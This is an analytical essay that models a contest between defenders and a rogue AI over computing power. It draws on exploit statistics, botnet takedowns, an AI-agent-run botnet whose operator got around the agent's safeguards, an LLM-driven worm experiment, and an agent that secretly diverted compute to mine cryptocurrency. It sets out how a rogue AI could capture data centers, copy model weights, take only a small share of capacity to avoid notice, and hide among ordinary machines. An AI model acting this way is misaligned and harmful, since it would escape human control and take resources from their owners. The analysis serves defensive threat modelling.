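AI has sharply increased the number of flaws being found. Newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures in Greig (2026), *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Half of the flaws that AI finds let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, according to Markovic (2026), *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

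In July the security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited just 1 percent of AI-discovered vulnerabilities, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). A VulnCheck researcher said that AI was, for the time being, helping people find flaws more than exploit them. Still, attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate.

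Google attributes the increase mainly to attackers quickly turning dangerous flaws into working attacks, rather than to a large number of new zero-day exploits. Its researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare the old and new versions of a program, identify the flaw that the patch fixed, and write an exploit for machines that haven't installed the patch yet.

A campaign in the late summer of 2026 shows how fast attackers can exploit newly published flaws. In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, written for an investment firm, Ezra and Zhang (2026) describe a single operator who used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days, and went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in less than four hours. The main attack began the next morning and compromised 11 organizations in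 26 seconds. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries.

The attack used a cheap model with downloadable weights, so an attacker doesn't need access to a leading lab's system. In November, Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant also reported an AI framework that exploited patched flaws without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

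Attackers could exploit flaws quickly even before AI. Hall describes a Windows flaw that was patched in November 2014. Somebody published an exploit one day after the patch came out, and attackers were using it two days later. Quick exploitation is now common. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026).

Defenders haven't kept up. Owners take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, even though these are the flaws owners have the most reason to fix (Poireault 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). If owners patch at a steady rate with that median, about 95 percent of vulnerable machines are still unpatched after the first week.

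The delay also means an attacker doesn't have to depend on any single flaw. An organization that used all the affected software and took 87 days to apply each patch would have had about 30 exploited flaws unpatched at any time in 2025, and would have about 50 at the 2026 rate.

Attackers can even start before the patch exists. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it concerned, and who could have exploited it well before the public patch. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw secret while they prepare the fix, on the assumption that attackers can't find it from a rumor.

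### Does a stock of exploits become a flow?

If AI can produce exploits on demand, how long each one lasts matters less. An attacker's average number of working exploits is the rate at which it acquires them times their average life. With RAND's figure of 6.9 years for average life, an attacker could maintain ten zero-day exploits by acquiring about 1.45 a year. If exploits lasted only a month, it would need 120 a year, about 83 times as many.

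AI may have cut the time to write an exploit by more than that. The print-management agents took less than four hours, while the median in the RAND data was 22 days, over 130 times as long. The comparison favors the agents, because they exploited flaws that were already public, while RAND's exploits were for secret ones. But attackers can already use computing power to write exploits for published flaws as they need them. In some attacks they may write a new one for each target.

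There is less evidence about zero-day exploits. In May 2026, Google reported in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had for the first time caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had developed. The attacker planned to use the exploit on a wide scale, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack.

That episode also shows why a flow of new exploits has a downside for the attacker. Defenders can run the same searches and may fix flaws that an attacker was saving. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that in the human market for zero-day exploits, more searching would lower persistence, which would make attackers use their exploits sooner and lower the price of each one.

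In the model, attackers become much less patient when exploits don't last as long, even though the exploits keep most of their value. If an exploit is used up by a single use, halving its persistence from 0.9 to 0.45 lowers its value only from 0.63 to 0.52, because the attacker can still use it right away. But the threshold for using it falls from 0.51 to 0.21, so the attacker acts on nearly four in five opportunities instead of half. Heavy AI bug-hunting by defenders might therefore lead to more attacks at first, from attackers who expect to lose their exploits anyway.

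How much an attacker's stock of exploits shrinks depends on how often two AI systems find the same flaws. RAND's low rediscovery rate may not hold for AI systems, since it was probably due in part to people using different methods. Models trained on similar data and given the same popular software could easily find the same flaws.

A recent case is relevant to this question but doesn't settle it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each company, working on its own, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in certain encryption methods that help secure the internet. Both made their discoveries in recent months, during tests of unreleased models. The weaknesses are as old as the algorithms themselves.

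If the two companies found the same weaknesses, this is a striking case of rediscovery, because flaws that had gone unnoticed for as long as the algorithms existed were found twice within a short time. If they found different ones, it suggests that there were several such weaknesses that anyone with a strong enough model could find. The statement names no algorithms, gives no exact dates and doesn't indicate whether the findings overlap, so outsiders can't calculate a rediscovery rate from it. The companies evidently expect others to find such weaknesses too. They note that American labs aren't the only research labs, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

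The episode also shows that a flaw can remain usable long after it is discovered. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but fixing a mathematical weakness means replacing the algorithm in every system that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years moving to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. They say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public, and they have restricted access to the findings. An attacker that found a practical way to exploit such a weakness could use it against every system that hadn't switched, for months after the defenders knew about it.

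### What kind of good an exploit is

An exploit is non-rival across targets, meaning that using it against one does not in itself use it up for the others. But it loses value as other people learn of it, because they can remove the flaw. This makes it more like a trade secret than a theorem or an artillery shell. The owner of a trade secret can use it in any number of factories at once, but each use risks revealing it, and the owner can't take it back from a competitor who has worked it out.

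Victims can copy exploits too. When they analyze an attacker's code to defend themselves, they also learn how to carry out the attack. Outsiders can do the same with code that spreads beyond its target, as Stuxnet's did, and anybody could use EternalBlue once it was public. Copying can help defenders in a two-way contest. Welchia entered machines through the same flaw as Blaster, and defenders could retake a rogue AI's machines in the same way if it had left the flaw open, but a careful attacker would patch each machine as soon as it had taken it.

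The epidemic models assume a constant infection rate, which is a good approximation within a single outbreak. If owners patch at a steady rate, with a median time to patch of 87 days, only about 0.3 percent of vulnerable machines get the patch during a ten-hour outbreak. Automatic patching could change that, but only if a patch existed and reached most machines within hours.

The ammunition view fits better over months and against defenders who patch promptly. Against such defenders, each exploit may work for only one wave of attacks, so the attacker needs another for the next. But the attacker's stock of exploits still limits the number of waves, not the number of hosts each wave can reach. An attacker doesn't need ten times as many exploits to attack ten times as many machines if they all run the same software. If the machines are divided equally among ten systems with no flaws in common,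 one exploit reaches only a tenth of them.

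## Are compromised machines lost like troops or captured?

One exploit can reach many machines, but its value to the attacker depends on what happens to each machine afterward. The attacker can destroy a machine or capture it and put it to work, and the defenders may later clean and recover it. Lanchester's equations cover only destruction, while the epidemic and two-way equations assume capture. Real attackers mostly capture machines, but they often fail to keep them, and some captured machines are worth thousands of times as much as others.

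### Destroyed, captured or returned

Suppose the defenders hold 1,000 machines and the attacker holds 100. If the attacker destroys one defended machine, the defenders' lead shrinks by one. If it captures the machine, the lead shrinks by two, because the attacker also gains one. To draw level, the attacker would have to destroy 900 machines but capture only 450.

For a small attacker, capturing machines is worth much more than twice as much as destroying them. If the defenders have 1,000 machines and the attacker has 100, destroying 100 of the defenders' machines cuts their 10-to-1 advantage to 9 to 1. Capturing those machines cuts it to 4.5 to 1 (900 against 200), because the defenders lose a tenth of their force while the attacker doubles its own. Under the square law, the defenders would go from 100 times the attacker's strength to 81 times if the machines were destroyed, or about 20 times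 if they were captured.

Cleaning a captured machine restores the full two points. If the defenders can't clean it, they can cut its power, which leaves them one point down instead of two. Capturing a machine that belongs to neither side, such as a stranger's home router, also changes the lead by one point, since the attacker gains a machine and the defenders lose none.

Destruction is often temporary too. An attack through software usually ruins data, not hardware, so the owner can reinstall the software and use the machine again. Until then the owner loses the machine's work, but the attacker doesn't gain it.

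Capture can also be partial. An attacker that wants to stay unnoticed may leave most of a machine's time to its owner. If it takes 10 percent, each capture changes the lead by only 0.2 machines, so an attacker can hold many machines and still have little computing power.

### Why machines resemble territory

Unlike exploits and stolen passwords, processing time is rival, because a processor can't spend the same second on both the attacker's work and its owner's. But the processor isn't used up the way an artillery shell is, and it can be used again afterward.

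This makes a machine more like land than ammunition. Whoever holds it gets a steady yield and can try to keep others out, but the other side can take it back.

In a 2025 RAND paper on ways to counter a rogue AI, Vermeer considers a defense that relies on this rivalry. The defenders would release "digital vermin", which 112.ua's *How to Stop a Rampant AI* describes as programs that spread through networks and compete with the AI for computing resources. In effect, the defenders would occupy the territory themselves. Vermeer calls the idea speculative and warns that people could lose control of such programs. Even if everything works, the vermin would take processing time from the machines' owners as well as from the AI.

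### How criminals fight over devices

Criminals have fought each other over compromised machines for years. A botnet is a network of compromised machines under one operator's control. Many botnets consist of home routers, cameras and similar devices, and their operators use them to flood websites with traffic. Trend Micro, a security company, describes routers as the battleground in a "worm war", in which the most powerful botnet is the one with the most routers.

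The botnet Mirai appeared in 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Halderman, Kallitsis and colleagues, 2017) follows its growth to a peak of 600,000 infections and describes how its variants competed for vulnerable hosts. The security company Avast reports that some variants shut rivals out of devices they have infected.

But capturing devices did not make these botnets self-sustaining. In *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, Griffioen and Doerr (2020) set up 7,500 decoy devices and analyzed 300 million attempts to compromise them. They found that Mirai and its variants would die out if their operators stopped seeding new infections. In epidemic terms, each infected device infected fewer than one other, on average, before it dropped out.

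A botnet of this kind can still be large. If each device stays infected for a day on average and infects 0.9 others in that time, operators who add 1,000 devices a day can maintain a botnet of 10,000. If they stop adding devices, it shrinks by about 10 percent a day.

When the authorities shut a botnet down, rival botnets can capture its devices. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged the alleged operator of a botnet called Rapper Bot, and the authorities seized its control servers. The operator lost the devices, but they remained vulnerable. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site about computer crime, reported that the remaining botnets divided them up and that a competitor called Aisuru quickly took its share. Hamid, in *FBI takes down major botnet but accidentally frees 95,000 devices*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that Aisuru got more than a quarter of the freed devices.

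The takedown eliminated one botnet but added about 24,000 devices (a quarter of 95,000) to another, Aisuru. That was 8 percent of the 300,000 devices Aisuru reportedly held that fall.

Restarting and cleaning the devices wouldn't have helped much. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network company Netscout, told KrebsOnSecurity that something else generally compromises such devices again within minutes after they go back online. If an owner cleans a device once a week and an attacker retakes it ten minutes later, the owner has sole control about 0.1 percent of the time.

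A larger operation in March 2026 had a more lasting effect. Authorities in the United States, Germany and Canada seized the control servers of Aisuru and three related botnets, which together held more than three million devices, according to the US Department of Justice. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* tracks the attack commands Aisuru's operators sent before and after the seizure. The commands stopped overnight and didn't resume for three weeks. They then averaged 521 a day, down from 1,559 before, and had not recovered by the summer.

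This is good evidence that a takedown can do lasting damage to a botnet. It doesn't show that the devices are safe, because Bitsight counted commands, not devices, and some devices may now belong to somebody else's botnet.

Governments have also cleaned devices directly. In 2024 the FBI, under court orders, removed a botnet that hackers backed by the Chinese government had built from consumer devices. Somebody tried to stop the cleanup by flooding the FBI's systems with traffic, but the attempt failed, according to the US Department of Justice. Defenders can therefore retake machines they don't own, even against resistance, if a court authorizes it.

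### A botnet that an AI operated

A botnet operator needs working control servers as well as captured devices. In the spring of 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal used Gemini CLI, a Google AI agent that can run commands on a computer, to manage a botnet of eight computers in a dental clinic. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* reconstructs the operation from 200 session logs. On March 23, the criminal typed one short instruction, and six minutes later the AI had a new control server running.

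All the information the AI needed for this fit in three text files totaling about five kilobytes. TrendAI argues that takedowns will have less impact if attackers can rebuild their servers faster than defenders can respond.

The case supports only part of that argument. The criminal was making a planned move while the old server was still running, not recovering from a seizure. The botnet also took longer than six minutes to return to full strength. The AI confirmed that all the computers had reconnected about two hours and 40 minutes after the instruction, although the criminal was away for part of that time.

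Copying the files can replace a lost server any number of times, but it can't replace the eight computers if the clinic cleans them. Captured machines also have to find the new server. Bitsight found that Aisuru's operators brought 123 new server addresses into use in a single week after the seizure, but the botnet still went silent. Its devices had been looking up the servers' addresses through an internet domain that the registry had suspended.

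The criminal also asked the AI for a program that would spread through a network by itself and infect as many machines as possible. The AI refused, although the criminal had bypassed its safeguards for other tasks.

### A worm that uses stolen graphics processors

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm and released it in an isolated test network. The worm uses a language model to plan each attack and doesn't depend on a fixed set of exploits. The 2025 model is free to download and runs on one data-center graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing.

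The network had 33 hosts, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small internet-connected devices. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, starting from a single machine and letting the worm work for seven days without human help. On average, it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 hosts and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. It therefore controlled 70 percent of the network and copied itself to 62 percent. (The paper gives 73.8 percent for the hosts it controlled, which matches 23.1 out of 31.3 instead of 23.1 out of 33.)

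Across all 15 runs, only 306 of 954 attempts, about one in three, produced a new copy. The worm spread as far as it did because its copies kept retrying hosts where earlier attempts had failed.

Three of the hosts had flaws that became public only after the model was trained. The worm received published information about these flaws while it was running, and it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Once somebody publishes a description of a flaw, every copy of the worm can use it.

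Reasoning is harder to share because most of the hosts couldn't run the language model. The worm's copies on those hosts were designed to send requests to a host with a GPU and wait for the responses. Each GPU in the experiment could handle about three to six requests at once. A captured camera or office computer can still give the worm access to new targets and may hold passwords that work elsewhere. But if the worm has no GPU available, its copies can't plan an attack.

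The standard epidemic equations leave this out, because they assume that every compromised machine adds equally to the spread. Suppose instead that reasoning is the bottleneck. Let G be the number of GPU hosts that the worm holds, c the number of copies that each can serve, and k the number of hosts that a copy captures per day while a GPU is serving it. The worm then captures kcG hosts per day. If a share g of them have suitable GPUs,

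dG/dt = gkcG

The growth rate is gkc, so it is proportional to the share of hosts with GPUs. (This holds while gc is less than 1. Above that, there are enough GPUs for every copy, and the growth rate is simply k.)

In the test network, five of the 33 hosts counted as GPU hosts, so g was about 0.15. If c is 5 and k is 0.2, the worm doubles in about 4.6 days. With only five GPU hosts per thousand machines, doubling would take 139 days. An attacker could speed this up by targeting GPU hosts first, but defenders could concentrate on protecting or cleaning those hosts.

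The main runs did not test this kind of growth. The researchers ran the reasoning on a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the network so that they could run many experiments in parallel. Each run could make about ten requests at a time from the start, and capturing a GPU host did not increase that number.

In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm full access to GPU hosts, and it succeeded in setting up the model there in 22 of 32 tries. Guan and colleagues describe the threat as self-sustaining, but in the main runs the worm never relied on GPUs it had captured. They showed that the main parts work, and it is plausible that the parts would work together.

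The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half of the network, an average doubling time of about 30 hours, compared with 53 minutes in Palisade's simulation. Each target required hundreds of requests to the model. The number of captured hosts grew roughly linearly at first, rather than exponentially, and then leveled off. The fixed supply of reasoning may have held the worm back once more than about ten copies were active, but it can't explain the first days, when there were fewer copies. The worm probably also took the easy hosts early and had only difficult ones left.

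Conditions strongly favored the worm. The researchers had planted at least one vulnerability on every host, every host could reach every other, and the network had no defenders or security software. Even so, more than a third of the hosts had no working copy of the worm after a week. The worm would do much worse on a well-run network, particularly since it made no attempt to hide. But it used a small model from 2025, and most failed attacks came from errors in the code that model wrote. Newer models would make fewer such errors.

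### What stolen computing power is worth

If only hosts with powerful GPUs can do the reasoning, a rogue AI would gain little computing power from consumer devices. The botnet Kimwolf had taken over more than two million Android TV devices by January 2026, according to CyberScoop. If each device could do a thousandth of the work of a data-center GPU, which is a generous assumption, together they would equal about 2,000 GPUs. That is about 0.01 percent of the 15 to 20 million data-center GPUs that Guan and colleagues estimate Nvidia shipped in four years. The devices also couldn't run the worm's model, which needs a GPU with about 80 gigabytes of memory.

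Counting captured machines therefore greatly exaggerates the computing power an attacker has gained. The devices are still useful for flooding targets with traffic or disguising where an attack comes from. Dobbins told KrebsOnSecurity that Aisuru's operators appear to rent theirs out to people who want to disguise the source of their attacks.

Consumer machines may become more valuable, though. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes how small models are becoming more capable while ordinary hardware improves. Both trends raise g, the share of hosts that can run the model, in the growth equation. If every office computer could run it, the worm in the example would double in 3.5 days instead of 139. The machines might still add little to the world's total computing power, but scarce GPUs would no longer limit the worm's spread.

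Capturing a data center would shift the balance of computing power more than destroying it, because the attacker would gain what the defender lost. Suppose the defenders have ten equally large data centers and the rogue AI has one. If the AI captured five, it would have a majority of six to five, but if it destroyed five, it would still be outnumbered five to one.

A data center might also contain the weights of a more capable model. The AI could copy the weights elsewhere and keep the copy even after the defenders retook the building and cleaned the machines to recover their computing power.

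A rogue AI might not need to break in, because AI agents already work inside data centers with their owners' permission. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 an AI agent in China secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated, assesses the risk of rogue deployments inside AI companies.

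But a data center is much harder to hold than a router that nobody looks at, because it has staff and its owner can cut the power. In the example with ten data centers, the AI's first capture would change the score from 10–1 to 9–2. Cutting the power would make it 9–1, and cleaning the machines would restore it to 10–1.

The AI could try to avoid being noticed and shut down by using only a small part of the building's capacity. If it took 5 percent of one data center, the defenders' advantage would fall only to about 9.5 to 1, compared with 4.5 to 1 if it took the whole building.

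Even a short period of full control could be valuable. In one day, a data center with 100,000 GPUs does as much computing as two million TV devices would do in 50 days, again assuming that each device has a thousandth of a GPU's computing power. The owner would therefore have to decide quickly whether to cut the power, which could be difficult if hospitals or other customers depended on the same building.

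## Can defenders find the attacker's machines?

The owner of a data center can cut the power to a compromised machine only after identifying it. A rogue AI would try to make its machines look like everybody else's, while the defenders' servers have to stay visible to their users. *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare* (Kress, 2020) explains that the square law assumes each side sees the other's units perfectly. If only the attacker can see its targets, the defenders can lose even with a ten-to-one majority.

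### When only one side can aim

Deitchman (1962) worked out this case in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*. Guerrillas in an ambush aim at soldiers they can see, and the soldiers fire back into an area where the guerrillas might be. Let B be the number of visible units and G the number of hidden ones. Each hidden unit destroys g visible units per unit of time, and b measures how well the visible side's unaimed fire works:

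dB/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −bBG

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dB/dG = g/(bB), or bB dB = g dG. Integrating both sides gives

bB²/2 − gG = constant.

With starting numbers B₀ and G₀, the visible side therefore wins only if

bB₀²/2 > gG₀

The strength of the visible side, here the defenders, still grows with the square of its numbers, but b can be tiny. Suppose 100 hidden units sit among 10,000 machines that look alike, and a unit on either side destroys 0.1 enemies per time unit when it can aim. If the defenders must pick machines at random, b is 0.1/10,000, or 0.00001. Since gG₀ is 0.1 × 100, or 10, they need more than √(2 × 10/0.00001) units, or about 1,414, compared with just over 100 if they could aim.

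With 1,000 units against 100 hidden ones, the defenders lose. At the start they destroy one hidden unit per time unit and lose ten of their own, and 50 hidden units remain when the last defending unit is destroyed. If the defenders could aim, they would win, losing about five units.

If units on both sides are equally effective, the defenders need more than √(2PG₀) units, where P is the number of machines to search. If the attacker hides among 100 times as many machines, the defenders need ten times as many units.

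The last hidden machines are the hardest to find. Even if the 1,000 defenders took no losses, they would need about 69 time units to halve the hidden force, and another 69 to halve it again. Missing a few machines is usually more dangerous than missing a few enemy soldiers, because a rogue AI could regrow from a single copy.

Unlike soldiers firing into a forest, defenders of a network can cross off each machine they have checked. A thousand units that each check 0.1 machines per time unit would get through all 10,000 in 100 time units. In the same time, a random search would miss about 37 of the 100 hidden machines. But crossing machines off works only if the checks are reliable and the attacker can't retake a machine afterward.

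### The cost of checking innocent machines

Defenders might do better if they could recognize a compromised machine when they came across one. Gaver and Jacobs (1997) put this ability into the equations in *Attrition Modeling in the Presence of Decoys*, published in the journal *Naval Research Logistics*. They had peacekeepers in mind, whose opponents mix with civilians or set up decoys. Let D be the number of civilians or decoys, and a the rate at which a visible unit destroys enemies when it can aim. A visible unit that examines a real fighter recognizes it with probability p, and it mistakes a decoy for a fighter with probability q:

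dB/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −aB × pG/(G + D)

dD/dt = −aB × qD/(G + D)

The fraction G/(G + D) is the chance that a target met at random is a real fighter. If the visible side never shoots at a decoy (q = 0), it wins if

apB₀² > gG₀(G₀ + 2D)

Without decoys, and with p = 1, this is the square law. With 9,900 innocent machines and 100 hidden ones, the defenders need about 1,411 units even if they never make a mistake, almost exactly as many as when they were shooting blindly. Defenders with perfect judgment spare the innocent machines but save hardly any time, because they still have to examine them.

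Gaver and Jacobs give a numerical example with fewer decoys, in which 100 fighters are mixed with 50 civilians and the first side to lose 15 percent of its force is defeated. With equal firepower and perfect recognition, 120 peacekeepers lose and 130 win. When the peacekeepers recognize only 80 percent of the fighters they examine, 130 lose and 140 win.

How much the decoys matter depends on whether examining them takes time. Gaver and Jacobs mention an alternative, suggested by R. L. Helmbold, that ignores this time. If q is zero in that version, the decoys drop out of the equations and just over 100 units are enough. Defenders with the same perfect judgment need 14 times as many units if every check takes as much effort as an attack. Helmbold's version comes close to describing defenders whose software scans a whole network with little effort, but not analysts who take each suspicious machine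 apart by hand.

Partial information helps a great deal too. Kress describes a model in which the defenders can aim a share μ of their fire and the rest lands at random in the population:

dG/dt = −aB[μ + (1 − μ)G/P]

For the 100 units hidden among 10,000 machines, solving this together with dB/dt = −gG gives the following:

| Share of fire that defenders can aim | Units they need to win |
|---|---|
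| None | 1,414 |
| 1% | 785 |
| 10% | 307 |
| 50% | 141 |
| All | 100 |

If the defenders aim 1 percent of their fire, the force they need falls by nearly half, because a random shot has at most a 1 percent chance of hitting a hidden machine.

Defenders who aim poorly also disconnect innocent machines. In *Modeling Civilian and Militant Casualties in Asymmetric Wars*, Kress and MacKay (2025) calculated how often poor aim hits the wrong targets in the war in Gaza. If the same model applied to disconnecting computers, defenders who aimed 10 percent of the time would cut off about 860 innocent machines while removing the attacker's 100 hidden ones. Aiming half the time would reduce the number of innocent machines cut off to about 100. Owners can reconnect their machines, but until they do, each mistake reduces the defenders' compute majority.

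Gaver and Jacobs also sketch a version in which some units only search, others only attack, and a hidden unit can escape after a searcher finds it. If searchers take ten hours on average to find each hidden unit and lose track of it after one, only about 9 percent of these units are in view at any moment. Adding attackers would help little, because they would be waiting for targets.

### When one alarm is enough

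Defenders don't always have to find every machine separately. In Schramm and Dimitrov's model, a single alarm from a monitored "sentinel" machine starts patching across the whole network. Defenders can also use the model's equations to work out how much an attacker is likely to capture before patching starts.

Let β be the early growth rate of the infection, m the number of sentinels, and d the rate at which an infected sentinel raises the alarm. Of N machines, I are infected and S are still susceptible. Before discovery,

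dS/dt = −βSI/N

and the chance of discovery per unit of time is dmI/N. Both the shrinking of S and the risk of discovery are proportional to I/N, so I/N cancels when one divides one by the other. The chance that nobody has noticed the infection is then

(S/S₀)^(dm/β)

In Schramm and Dimitrov's example, malware starts on 100 of 100,000 machines and grows by about 1 percent per round. Each of 20 sentinels, once infected, has a 1 percent chance per round of raising the alarm. The chance of discovery reaches 50 percent after about 360 rounds, when the malware holds roughly 3,500 machines. After discovery, each machine has a 20 percent chance per round of installing the patch, so the infection shrinks by about a fifth each round.

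The exponent doesn't depend on the size of the network. With the same 20 sentinels in a network of a million machines, the attacker would still take about 3.4 percent of the machines, now 34,000, before the chance of discovery reached 50 percent. Adding machines doesn't help the defenders notice an outbreak unless they also add sentinels.

Faster malware can infect more of the network before it is discovered, because each infected sentinel has less time to raise the alarm. If the malware spread ten times as fast, it would hold about 29 percent of the network by the time it had a 50 percent chance of having been discovered. A slow attacker has to be much harder to recognize to spread as far.

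The defenders' success depends on a patch that works on every machine. If an AI got into each machine through a different flaw, the defenders might learn from one alarm that they were under attack, but not how to stop it.

### A simulation of cyber combat

An intruder that wants to stay for months has to escape discovery repeatedly. Spey and Rogozinski (2024) simulated this in *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat*, a study for the US Navy by the research organization CNA. In the model, each of two sides has a network to defend, teams that break into the other side's network, a stock of offensive weapons and a set of defensive tools. Countdown timers stand for the work of getting in and reaching a target.

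At every step, each defensive tool has a chance of detecting an intruder. If tool i detects a typical weapon with probability pᵢ, and w measures how hard this particular weapon is to detect, the chance that all n tools miss it is

(1 − p₁/w)(1 − p₂/w) … (1 − pₙ/w)

After detecting a team, the defenders can expel it and neutralize its weapon, which also expels any other team using that weapon. Skilled teams can lower their risk by pausing before they move. A team can target the enemy's weapons, its defensive tools, or "high-value locations". These locations earn points and represent gains outside the cyber domain, such as intelligence or control of a water plant. A side wins by collecting 1,000 points. The computer repeats each scenario hundreds or thousands of times.

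Spey and Rogozinski checked the model against a public database of real incidents. If the risk of detection is the same at every step, the number of intrusions that end at each step should fall by a constant proportion from one step to the next. They fitted this curve to 1,245 records, separately for durations reported in days, weeks, months and years. The fits explained 79 to 95 percent of the variation.

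This supports the shape of the curve reasonably well, but not a single detection rate. The records measured in days imply a 25 percent chance of detection per day, while those measured in years imply 31 percent per year. At 25 percent a day, almost no intrusion would last a year, so real intruders must differ enormously in how well they hide.

In the model, any one intruder's daily risk of getting caught never falls. Spey told CNA that he had "naively assumed" that intruders who avoided detection for several days would become less likely to get caught, and that he changed his mind because of the model. But an intruder that has lasted a year is probably one of the well-hidden ones, so defenders are less likely to catch it tomorrow than to catch a newcomer.

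The study's main finding is that intruders must be several orders of magnitude better at hiding than defenders are at detecting them. If an intruder stays for two years on average and defenders run their tools once every workday, 220 days a year, the daily chance of detection must be about 1 in 440. If the defenders have five tools, each can have only about a 1 in 2,200 chance per day of detecting the intruder. With 100 tools, each tool's chance falls to about 1 in 44,000.

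These numbers are right, but they are doubtful as a ratio of skill because they depend on how often the defenders look. If the defenders ran their tools every hour of an eight-hour workday, the same intruder, staying just as long, would seem eight times better at hiding. Still, a long stay requires a very low risk of detection at each test.

The requirement is even harder to meet for an attacker with many machines. If each of 100 compromised machines had an independent 1 in 440 chance of detection per workday, defenders would find one of them within about four workdays on average. If they could then recognize the others by the same malware, the attacker might lose them all. A large hidden force is easier to discover than a small one, a benefit to defenders that Deitchman's equations leave out.

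Spey and Rogozinski also found that, when both sides are equally skilled, offensive teams do best if they ignore the enemy's cyber forces and pursue goals outside the cyber domain. Destroying one of 20 defensive tools barely improves an intruder's chances. Destroying weapons helps only if the enemy runs out, and an enemy with two teams does as well with three weapons as with 50. They concede that the result is partly due to the design, because points decide the winner and neither side can lose points it has earned.

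If the finding holds, wearing down the enemy's capability is a waste of effort in this kind of contest, which counts against using attrition models for it. The finding applies less well to a rogue AI. A navy that loses access to an enemy network still has its ships, but the AI can't exist without computers, so the defenders' main goal is to remove its machines.

### How long intruders stay hidden

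Recent figures for how long real intruders go unnoticed range from days to more than a year. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a median of three days across 661 cases that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025, mostly at organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on investigations in 2025, gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. An article on the news site SecureWorld, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), reports that IBM's annual study of data breaches found an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it.

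| Cases | Time before detection |
|---|---|
| Sophos, customers with continuous monitoring | Median 2 days |
| Sophos, customers who called in an incident team | Median 5 days |
| Mandiant, all cases | Median 14 days |
| Mandiant, espionage | Median 122 days |
| Mandiant, intrusions with the BRICKSTORM backdoor | Average 393 days |

Some of the gap comes from comparing medians with averages, which a few very long intrusions can pull up. More of it comes from differences in the intruders' goals. Criminals who lock a victim's files have to reveal themselves to collect a ransom, and in 14 percent of Mandiant's cases the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attacker. A rogue AI trying to stay hidden would be more like the spies. All of these figures leave out intruders nobody has found.

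The BRICKSTORM intruders lasted so long because they stayed on equipment such as network appliances, where ordinary security software can't run. Many victims also kept activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they noticed the intrusion, they could no longer see how the intruders had got in.

Even two weeks is a long time for an attacker that spreads. If the risk of detection is constant, a median of 14 days means an average of about 20. If defenders took that long to find and clean each machine, the number of compromised machines would grow as long as each one captured another within 20 days. Guan and colleagues' AI worm doubled about every 30 hours on its undefended test network. The comparison is rough because Mandiant measures the time until an organization first notices an intrusion, and finding the remaining machines takes longer.

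Defenders may also find a compromised machine without knowing who controls it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. A rogue AI could hide its machines in an ordinary criminal's botnet just as well as in an innocent office network.

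### Attackers have to search too

Deitchman's model arguably puts the defenders at too great a disadvantage, because it assumes the attacker aims perfectly. Real attackers have to look for weak machines. Code Red tried addresses at random, and infected machines in Schramm and Dimitrov's model also pick their targets at random.

The objection can change which side wins. If the attacker searches the 10,000 machines as blindly as the defenders do, both sides are firing into an area and the linear law applies. The 1,000 defenders who lost to 100 hidden units would then beat them and lose only 100 of their own. Searching can also give the attacker away, as Code Red's probes did.

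But attackers usually have the easier search. Once they are inside an organization, they can often look up their targets. Sophos found that intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to go after the Active Directory server, which holds a list of the organization's users and computers. They went unnoticed for a median of three days.

Many attackers can break in without looking for a software flaw. In 67 percent of Sophos' cases, the root cause was a stolen password or another failure of identity checks. An intruder who logs in with an employee's password looks much like that employee, which makes the intruder harder for defenders to find.

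Vulnerable machines also stay that way for a long time. In the cases where Sophos could identify the flaw, attackers exploited it a median of 322 days after the maker had published a warning or patch. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attackers now begin exploiting a flaw, on average, about seven days before the patch comes out. Both figures can be true because Sophos measured when individual break-ins happened, while Mandiant measured when exploitation of a flaw began. An attacker's list of vulnerable machines can therefore stay useful for most of a year, while a defender's list of compromised machines may be out of date as soon as the attacker moves.

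Defenders who want to get rid of a rogue AI have to find every machine from which it could spread again, while an attacker can skip any machine that looks difficult and try the next one.

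## What a compute majority is worth against a rogue AI

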